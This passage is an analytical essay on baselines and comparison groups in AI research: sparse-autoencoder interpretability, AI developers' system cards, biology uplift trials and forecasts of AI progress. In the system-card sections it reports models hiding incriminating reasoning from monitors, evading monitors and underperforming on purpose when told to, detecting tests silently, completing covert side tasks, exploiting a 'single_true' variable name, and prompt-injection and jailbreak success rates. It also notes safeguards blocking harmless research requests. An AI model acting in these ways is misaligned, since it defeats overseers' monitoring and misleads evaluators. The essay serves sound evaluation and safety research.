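| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing | about 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These are the paper's headline figures, and the best results for partly random autoencoders come from the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which is a looser limit than it seems because it lets the direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, up to 36% of the direction's squared length can be learned. It can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with a concept that was unrelated to it at the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

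Directions fixed completely at random are a stricter control, and trained autoencoders beat them on two measures. With random directions, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 in another. After the earlier correction for guessing, with 0.5 as the no-skill score, the editing ranges become 0.44–0.48 and 0.14–0.24, so random directions lost about half of the gain or more. Reconstruction and editing therefore depend on learning more than the headline figures suggest.

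Training the directions hardly changed the probing score. With 225 latents active, fixed random directions scored 0.70, the same as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents, because among tens of thousands of random directions some will line up with almost any concept, and the test keeps only the best.

The researchers used artificial data to show a different weakness of reconstruction as a measure. They built each list of 100 numbers by adding together about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, some directions occurred much more often than others. All four types of autoencoder reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth recovered 43%.

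An autoencoder can reconstruct well with the wrong directions because it has many to choose from. In a space of 100 dimensions, twenty directions picked at random would capture about 20% of the variance. Choosing a suitable twenty out of 3,200 for each list captures far more, even if none of them is a true direction. When all the true directions were equally common, however, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them, while another, which explained about 67% of the variance, recovered three out of 3,200.

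### Probes and the choice of a fair rival

Researchers can check a metric by applying an interpretability tool to a random network. If the score stays high even though the network has learned nothing, a gain in that score is weak evidence for any tool. They can check the tool itself by comparing it with a simpler method on a task where the metric is not in doubt, such as classifying texts with known labels. This second comparison matters because a tool can reconstruct real activations far better than its random counterpart and still be less useful than a simpler method.

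The standard competing method is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, records the model's activations, and fits a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on raw activations with probes on autoencoder latents across 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. The autoencoder probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two groups of texts.

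In principle, latents add no information, since the encoder calculates them from the same activations. A linear probe could even copy the weights that the encoder uses for a single latent. Researchers hoped that latents would help a probe find sensible concepts when it had too little data to find them otherwise. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested the methods with as few as two training examples, with groups of very unequal size, with wrong labels and with test texts unlike the training texts.

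They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a probe scores a text with the property higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For most of the tests, they imagined a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and they tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the result on separate test data.

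With ample, balanced data, adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered the imagined researcher's average test performance. The researcher chose one for 14 of the 113 datasets. Performance can fall this way because each extra method is another chance to pick a probe that scored well in validation by luck. Autoencoder probes also brought no meaningful average improvement with scarce data, unequal groups or wrong labels, and they often generalised worse to unfamiliar texts. One latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

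Much of an earlier positive result came from a weak baseline. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. They used the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in a text, whereas ordinary probes often use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes' win rate against last-token probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Only the autoencoder probes used the whole text in that comparison, and the win rate fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni's team added a simple baseline probe that learns which tokens to use.

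### Prompting and steering

Researchers also use latents to steer a model, by fixing a latent at a high value so that the model writes about the corresponding concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with other methods for steering and detecting concepts, on two Gemma models and 500 concepts per task. One simple method, difference of means, finds a direction for a concept by taking the average activations on texts that contain it and subtracting the average on texts that do not. Researchers can then detect the concept by measuring how far new activations point in that direction, and steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations. For each concept, 144 training examples were enough.

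The simplest way to steer a model is to prompt it to include the concept. An AI judge gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the original instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that repeatedly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

Prompting steered the model best, followed by further training. For detection, methods based on the model's activations, such as difference of means, did best. The autoencoders were uncompetitive on both tasks and scored below difference of means in each.

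Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly to blame. Language models wrote the descriptions of the autoencoder latents in AxBench, and a latent with the wrong description will steer towards the wrong concept. They instead matched latents to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

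The result shows that some latents can control a model's writing much better than AxBench suggested, but it covers a favourable selection. The researchers kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters, one of which tested steering ability, and chose the strength for each match from 20 values. Their method also needs labelled posts, which removes the autoencoder's main advantage over difference of means.

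They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, since developers train language models to follow instructions. That matters to someone who wants to know whether a latent represents baseball, but much less to someone who wants a poem about it.

### Discovery without labels

A better reply from defenders of autoencoders is that probes can only find what a researcher already knows to look for. A probe for deception has to be trained on labeled examples of deception, whereas an autoencoder is trained without labels and so might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

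Kantamneni and colleagues tested something close to this by using latents to look for faults in their datasets. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Using another latent, they found sentences in a grammar dataset that were wrongly labelled as correct. A vote among three language models differed from a quarter of that dataset's labels.

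In both cases, ordinary probes revealed the same fault that the autoencoder had. The probe for AI text, for example, responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. This only partly answers the defenders, because the researchers found both faults with the autoencoder first, and confirming a fault is easier than noticing one. The probes also relied on labels, even if some were wrong, and no labels are available in a search for unknown concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge another advantage of autoencoders, which can separate several features where a probe finds only a single direction.

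Reading the neurons directly needs no labels either. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that most neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of parameters. In an early image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata presents the general claim as a working hypothesis. If it is right, autoencoders should have to beat the network's own neurons. Claims that neurons are easy to interpret also need a random-network control, since Heap and colleagues found easily described latents in networks that had learned nothing.

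The best evidence for discovery comes from a newer tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaced the list of latents with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. The two train together to reduce the reconstruction error. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

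Plausible descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, because a language model can write fluently about anything. The researchers therefore checked the audit findings with independent methods. They also tested whether AI agents could work out what was wrong with a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned, so the correct answer was known. Agents with the new tool did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without the model's training data. This supports the defenders' claim that tools can discover what nobody has labelled, but it does not show that sparse autoencoders are good at it.

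### What the laboratories changed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a change of direction in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Smith and seven co-authors, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to problems that matter directly for AI safety. Three of the co-authors had also worked on the probing study. The team now measures its progress on tasks that can be tested on current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, opens with an influential Anthropic study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested.

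Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

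The baseline results are only part of the reason for this shift. Lindsey also points to recent misbehaviour by AI systems, which investigators need to explain, and to the risk that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

The natural baseline for a monitor of internal activity is a monitor that reads only the model's written reasoning and outputs. If models write down less of their reasoning, that baseline will get weaker. The internal monitor's gain could then grow even if the monitor has not improved, so developers should also report how often it catches known cases of misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms.

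## Comparison groups in the safety reports of AI developers

AI developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, when they release a model, and they choose for themselves which comparisons to make.

Three reports from autumn 2026 use very different comparison groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model the company released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applies the critical capability levels (CCLs) that the company defines in advance in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

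| What the developer tested | Developer | Comparison | In the developer's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful requests | OpenAI | Earlier model | "performed on par with or better than GPT‑5.6 Sol" |
| Misaligned behaviour | Anthropic | Earlier model | "a slight regression on overall misaligned behavior compared to Opus 5" |
| Cyberattack skills | Anthropic | Earlier model | "substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations" |
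| General abilities | Anthropic | Rivals' models | "a new state-of-the-art on several third-party benchmarks" |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | OpenAI | Human experts | "The 80th-percentile expert performance of 36.4%" |
| Ability to do AI research | Anthropic | Its own staff | "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" |
| Effect on the pace of AI research | Google | Pace without the model | "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" |
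| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Fixed threshold | "falls short of the CB-2 threshold for functionally replacing rare expert talent" |
| Cyberattack skills | OpenAI | Fixed threshold | "we believe that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold" |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation | Google | Fixed threshold | "CCL Assessment" |
| Predictions about altered viral shells | OpenAI | Simple model and fixed threshold | "a simple baseline using ESM-2" |
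| Working around safety controls in internal use | Anthropic | Nothing | "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions" |

The last figure is hard to interpret. One completion in 10,000 is rare for a single user, but a company that runs 100 million completions would see up to 10,000 such cases. The figure also includes only the cases that the monitors caught.

### Earlier models and rivals

A comparison with an earlier model shows change but gives little information about the remaining danger. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads. The defence succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell by a factor of 18. But attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 0.21% of the time, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰,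 or 19%, in 100 attempts and 88% in 1,000. OpenAI accounts for repeated attempts in its tests of long conversations with attackers, which the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all n attempts.

The choice of test questions can also make an earlier model look worse than it was. Suppose two models each give in to 5% of an attacker's prompts, independently of each other. If the attacker keeps only the prompts that defeated the older model, the older model fails on all of them and the newer one on 5%, although they are equally safe. Real models share weaknesses, so the effect is smaller. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to overcome a model's refusals, came from attacker programs instructed to defeat past GPT models. The company acknowledges that the older models' low refusal rates are expected for this reason. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that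 had supplied no training data for Astra. This guards against leakage but does not remove the selection bias, since that attacker also targeted past models. The tests in which attackers adjust to each model's replies provide a better comparison.

A third problem arises when the ability to detect misbehaviour changes. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. If the monitor caught half as large a share of Astra's bad acts, the same behaviour would produce half the flags. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain without a test of how many planted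 cases the monitor finds for each model. Anthropic reports a similar problem with Mythos 5.1, which is among its most capable models at completing covert side tasks undetected.

Comparisons with earlier models can hide a large total change over several releases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, calls this "ratcheting". If each model scores five points higher than the one before, six releases add 30 points, though every report can truthfully describe a small increase. A comparison with a trend has the same weakness. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up its research was "in line with current trends", which is reassuring only if the trend is safe.

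Comparing a new model with rivals' models can help show how much its release adds to what attackers can already get. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reported scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that Astra adds something new. However, OpenAI measured its highest cyberattack scores without the safeguards that ordinary users face, so the gap between the products on sale could be quite different.

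Differences in testing methods make comparisons between models more uncertain. Anthropic's figures for other companies' models are "generally drawn from those developers' published results or public leaderboards", and agent scores can vary a lot with the software around the model. OpenAI changed its scoring method for another cyberattack test, ExploitBench, between two of its system cards, and the change slightly raised the scores.

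### Which humans, and under what conditions

Human scores are a steadier standard because they do not rise with every model release, but they depend on whom the developer recruited, what the participants earned and how much time they had. OpenAI's test of finding errors in laboratory procedures has 156 questions and a threshold based on 12 experts with PhDs, whose 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals.

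This threshold is imprecise because it is based on only 12 people. The usual formula puts the 80th percentile between the third- and fourth-best scores, so it depends mostly on two people's scores. An interval from the sixth-best score to the best would contain the 80th percentile of all such experts about 91% of the time. If the best of the twelve scored above 48%, Astra's unadjusted score would lie inside that interval.

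Wei and co-authors reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation in 2025 and found such small samples often. As McCaslin and colleagues summarise their advice, evaluators should:

- calculate in advance how many people they need, and avoid recruiting a biased sample
- give comparable statistics for people and models, with the uncertainty in both
- give people enough time, suitable tools and a reason to do well, such as pay for high scores

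The review also warns that evaluators sometimes shorten a test for people to save money, which makes the two scores harder to compare.

STREAM turns much of this into rules for a developer's report. Five of its 28 criteria concern baselines. A developer that uses a human baseline must at least state how many people took part, their qualifications, their scores, the time they were allowed and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also state how it recruited them, the uncertainty in their scores, their incentives and the time they actually spent on a typical question. OpenAI's account of its laboratory test gives the number of experts and their degrees but not their time limit or pay.

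STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, requires a developer without a human baseline to explain why. The two main reasons it accepts are that a human test would be too expensive, illegal or unsafe, and that it would be uninformative, for example because weaker models already far exceed experts. The developer must then offer another comparison, such as a panel's judgement of what score would be worrying. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer that openly describes a poor baseline can still receive full credit.

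Practice has fallen well short of these standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that they included many details inconsistently and that all three omitted a few. That July, a table in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed human and AI baselines for Anthropic's biological and chemical tests but no such tests for DeepSeek's R1. Benchmarks outside safety have the same problem. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks, mostly tests of questions about images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people tested.

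Researchers also disagree about whom to recruit. McCaslin and colleagues expect experts to be the most informative group for many chemical and biological tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A comparison with experts shows whether a model could replace scarce specialists, while ordinary adults are closer to the people who might become a new threat with a model's help. Experts may disagree too much to set a clear standard, as they did when judging research proposals. With either group, an old human score can go out of date, like that of the 2024 superforecasters on ForecastBench.

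### Thresholds and the scores behind them

A fixed threshold prevents ratcheting, but the developer has to choose it, and many thresholds include a comparison with people. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), AI companies have converged on "non-expert uplift", meaning help that would let people without expertise do something dangerous. Anthropic's lower level, CB-1, concerns help for someone with a basic technical background, and its higher level, CB-2, concerns replacing rare experts. In September, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

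OpenAI admits that turning such a definition into a test score is difficult for several new tests. It set some thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A naive baseline can make the scores easier to interpret. In one test, the model predicts how well altered versions of a viral shell will assemble, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual rankings. A simple method based on ESM-2, an openly available protein model, scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528, and the threshold is 0.600. Astra therefore covered 77% of the distance from the simple method's score to the threshold.

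A test that OpenAI has now retired shows what can go wrong without a baseline for random guessing. For each task, the model received five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. The threshold was 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0.0%, and OpenAI recorded Astra as below the threshold. But a program that guesses at random would be right 20% of the time. Even if the test had only 43 tasks, one for each target protein in the data, the program would have less than a 0.01% chance of getting them all wrong.

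Ignorance alone therefore does not explain Astra's score well. OpenAI had not told the model how many candidates were correct, so it may have named several or none. Refusals probably do not explain the score either, because a version without refusal training also scored 0.0%. OpenAI retired the test partly because some earlier versions of the model worked out how many were correct from a variable name containing "single_true". If OpenAI had put 20% beside the threshold, readers would have seen immediately that 0.0% measured something other than biological knowledge.

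In another test, the model predicts which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus and its host evolve. The score is a negative log-likelihood, which falls as the model gives more probability to the mutations that occur. If OpenAI averages over mutations and uses natural logarithms, a program that gives all N possible mutations the same probability scores ln N, which is 11.5 if N is 100,000 and 13.8 if N is a million. Astra scored 13.13, so it could be better or worse than this program, depending on N.

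The threshold for the same test, 9.40, may be too demanding as a measure of ability. It draws partly on a baseline that uses mutations seen repeatedly in other lines of the experiment, but the model receives past data only from the line it must predict. Some of the gap between Astra and the threshold may reflect this missing information.

### A trial with novices

Tests of a model alone cannot show how much it helps people. Uplift trials measure this directly by giving one group an AI system and the internet, and another group only the internet. Many of these trials have been small. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) had 10 participants for its written and multiple-choice questions and 47 for its longer programming tasks, and most of the 47 did only one task.

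*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving them all four hours of training in using AI, they randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Participants worked without guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study.

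The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers who assessed the work did not know which group had produced it. The main outcome, which they had registered in advance, was completing a sequence of three tasks that stands in for work that could be misused.

Four people in the AI group completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Applied to the internet group's rate, this interval gives a success rate with AI of anywhere from 1.6% to 17%. The trial is therefore consistent with AI making novices much less successful or more than twice as successful.

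### Why "no significant difference" is not "no uplift"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if AI made no difference. With only nine successes in total, almost no result would be surprising. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

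A standard calculation shows how much larger the trial should have been. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two success rates. For an 80% chance of detecting an increase with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. Doubling a rate of 6.6% requires about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

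A developer who wants to claim that a model is safe should instead state in advance the largest acceptable uplift, then show that the whole interval lies below it. If the limit were a doubling, this trial would fail, because the interval extends to 2.62. Under the usual test, a small or badly run trial tends to produce "no significant difference", which sounds reassuring. But a small trial also produces a wide interval, so it cannot support a claim of safety when the limit is set in advance.

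The trial's other results lean towards some uplift. On the easiest of the later tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of significance. The difference was significant among people who attended at least 90% of the sessions, but this is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone who entered the trial, because attendance was not randomised. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached each step but one. But the steps are not independent, since nobody can reach a late step without the earlier ones.

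After seeing how few people had finished, they also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the same upper limit as before, by coincidence) and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is more informative than the main result, but they had not originally planned the analysis, and it assumes that the tasks have something in common.

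These results do not set an upper limit on how much today's models could help. The models in the trial are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Their participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although users can photograph an experiment and ask what went wrong. On the task where the researchers checked, participants who used the models more were not more successful. The trial is therefore compatible with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training.

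### A control group with AI in its search results

The internet group's conditions will be harder to define in future trials. Hong and colleagues blocked the websites of AI companies and the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Four of the 76 participants admitted occasionally using AI to help them study, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, so the internet without AI was a strong baseline.

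Blocking AI summaries measures the total effect of AI, but it makes the control group resemble internet users of several years ago. Leaving the summaries in place shows what a new model adds to the tools people already have. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed with the old internet, 8% with today's search engines and 10% with a new model. Novices with the model succeed twice as often as those with the old internet, but only a quarter more often than those with today's search engines.

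Developers may prefer the second figure, the gain over existing tools, since one company cannot withdraw its rivals' products. But existing tools improve with each release, so this comparison can hide a large cumulative gain. If five successive releases each raise the success rate by a quarter, the rate roughly triples (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), though each trial shows only a modest gain. A trial with three groups solves this problem but costs more. One group gets no AI, one gets the search engines that people currently use, and one gets the new model. A developer that cannot afford this should at least describe exactly which AI tools the control group could use, and keep one set of conditions unchanged from trial to trial.

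### The case for and against naive baselines in safety work

Cost is a good objection to frequent uplift trials. The Boston participants attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to about 22,600 hours of work. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that would cost about $450,000 before any laboratory expenses, and the trial was still too small. Cost is a much weaker objection to naive baselines for automated tests. It costs nothing to work out that a guesser would score 20% on questions with one correct answer in five, and a simple statistical method usually costs little to run.

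Developers also have reason to keep some details secret, because a detailed account of where novices fail, or of how a model overcame a difficulty, could help someone with bad intentions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Secrecy seldom justifies omitting a guessing rate or the score of a public method, because these rarely reveal anything sensitive.

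Another objection is that some naive baselines are trivial. A program that does nothing cannot turn a software flaw into a working attack, so reporting its score of zero beside Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would add nothing. Checking for leakage from the training data was more useful. When given one known flaw, Astra failed to exploit it and instead used another that it recalled from training. OpenAI therefore tested flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol.

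On tests of refusal, a trivial baseline gets the top score. A model that refuses every request scores 100% on harmful prompts, and an agent that ignores all instructions is immune to prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by also measuring how often their models refuse harmless requests. A report has to give both numbers, and an agent benchmark should likewise score refusals and completed tasks separately.

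A score near the naive baseline is also harder to trust in safety work than elsewhere. A student who scores 20% on a test with five options per question probably does not know the answers, but an AI model with the same score may have refused some questions, received poor instructions or underperformed on purpose. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected when told to. A score far below chance is a useful warning, which readers can recognize only if they know the chance score, because a model that avoids correct answers must know something about them.

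In exchange-rate research, weak baselines do the most harm because they make worthless forecasts look good. Strong baselines can be just as harmful in safety work, where the dangerous error is to underestimate a model. Suppose novices succeed at a task 10% of the time alone and 25% of the time with an AI model, while the model alone succeeds 40% of the time and a top expert 45%. A developer who compares the model with the expert can report that the model falls short, even though it makes novices two and a half times as successful. A weak baseline causes the opposite error, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that careless or rushed human participants can make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

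How much evidence should trigger a precaution depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a dangerous model is k times as harmful as restricting a harmless one, restriction is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + k). With k = 20, that threshold is about 5%, far below the level of proof a scientist would want before announcing an effect. But needless restrictions also do harm. Fable 5.1's safeguards still block some harmless requests, including some from researchers with legitimate work in biology or computer security, and Anthropic accepts this for the sake of caution.

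## Forecasts of AI progress against a trend line

The no-change forecast is hard to beat for exchange rates but very easy to beat for AI. Scores on most benchmarks rise from year to year, so predicting some improvement is usually more accurate than predicting none. A more demanding naive baseline is a trend line, which assumes scores will keep rising at their past average rate. This is the no-change forecast with drift added, a method that failed for exchange rates in 1983.

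### When drift is worth adding

Suppose that a score follows a random walk with drift d per month and shocks of standard deviation s. As before, the no-change forecast has an expected squared error of (dh)² + hs² after h months, against hs² for a forecaster who knows the drift. A real forecaster has to estimate it. The average change over m past months has a variance of s²/m, and projecting it h months ahead multiplies that variance by h². The expected squared error of the trend line is therefore

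hs² + h²s²/m

The table shows these errors 12 months ahead, in units of s².

| Size of the drift | No change | Drift known | Drift estimated from 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = s | 156 | 12 | 14.4 |
| d = 0.05s | 12.36 | 12 | 14.4 |

Estimating the drift adds 2.4 to the error in both cases. This improves the forecast when it removes an error of 144, but makes it worse when it removes only 0.36. The two methods are equally accurate when d = s/√m, whatever the horizon. With 60 months of data, the drift must be at least 13% of the monthly shock for estimating it to improve the forecast. A currency whose drift is 5% of its monthly shock needs 400 months of data, or 33 years. The first forecasts in the 1983 study used 45 months.

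Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the same error formula, with a small correction for estimating the size of the shocks. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. For transistors, the logarithm fell by an average of 0.50 a year (a cost decline of about 39%), with yearly shocks of 0.24. The figures for American corn were 0.02 and 0.17. The price of coal had no detectable trend in 150 years, while the price of solar modules has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980.

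To test the method, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be at a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They made 6,391 such forecasts, and the errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for some correlation between successive changes. At 20 years, the formula gives an expected squared error of 20 + 400/5 = 100 times the variance of the yearly shock, and four fifths of that comes from misjudging the drift, because five changes are too few to estimate it well. The test also favours trend lines somewhat, because it includes only the 53 technologies, out of 66, whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, and a forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which those would be.

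AI capability resembles transistors more than corn in its ratio of drift to shock. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, on which the best models without extended reasoning rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025, a drift (d) of 0.8 points a month. The uneven steps between the six record-holders imply a monthly shock (s) of about 0.6, so d is somewhat larger than s. The estimate is rough, and the drift is bound to be positive because record scores can never fall. But d/s would have to be about ten times smaller before the no-change forecast became competitive with a trend line based on 60 months.

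When d = s, that trend line has a skill score of 1 − 14.4/156, or 0.91, against the no-change forecast. A forecaster who knew nothing about AI except its past scores could therefore report a large gain over that baseline.

### What experts expected in 2022

Many people who did know about AI underestimated its progress. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity in a tournament that included questions on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

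| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to an event that happens. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But better language models raise every score at once, so the results were far from independent, and the table may show little more than one large surprise. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 were $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram, while the actual cost was $7.50.

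A simple extrapolation would have come close to predicting later scores on MMLU. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 44% in September 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5% in March 2022. A straight line through these two points reaches 100% in April 2024 and then passes it, which is impossible. It is better to extend the logarithm of the odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because this can rise forever without the score passing 100%. This method gives 89% for May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which scored about 89%. The match is partly luck, and it is easier to choose the right scale after seeing the outcome. Still, a forecaster could have made this prediction in 2022 from the two published scores, at a time when superforecasters thought such progress very unlikely.

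The olympiad is harder to extrapolate because a gold medal is a single event, so a forecaster would first have needed a score that rises gradually towards it. A no-change forecast for the event itself would be that no AI system will ever win gold, and it would have done even worse than the superforecasters.

Across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, individual participants did not beat either a no-change algorithm or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly, both of which suit simple algorithms. The overall result therefore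 doesn't establish that a trend line beats experts on AI, although the results on the four benchmark questions suggest that it does.

### A projection of parity with superforecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a projection, which people can now check, of when AI models would match superforecasters on ForecastBench. The best model in the sample had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. The leading models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so closing the gap would take about 15 months at that rate. The institute projected parity in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

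An update by Bastani and colleagues put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with separate dates of June for dataset questions and August for market questions. The overall score is an average of the two halves, and its date is probably later than both because different models lead on each half. One system can match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June and another on market questions in August, before any single system does both.

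The institute announced likely parity in July 2026, about four months before the updated date and well inside both intervals. People who relied on judgement did worse. The October announcement, as posted on the Forecasting Research Institute's forum page, contrasts two forecasts from a podcast. The statistician Nate Silver expected parity to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In February 2026, the superforecasters on the institute's expert panel, who were its most optimistic group on this question, still gave a median date of 2028 for AI to beat the benchmark, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. Their date may still be right, because beating the benchmark is a stricter condition than parity.
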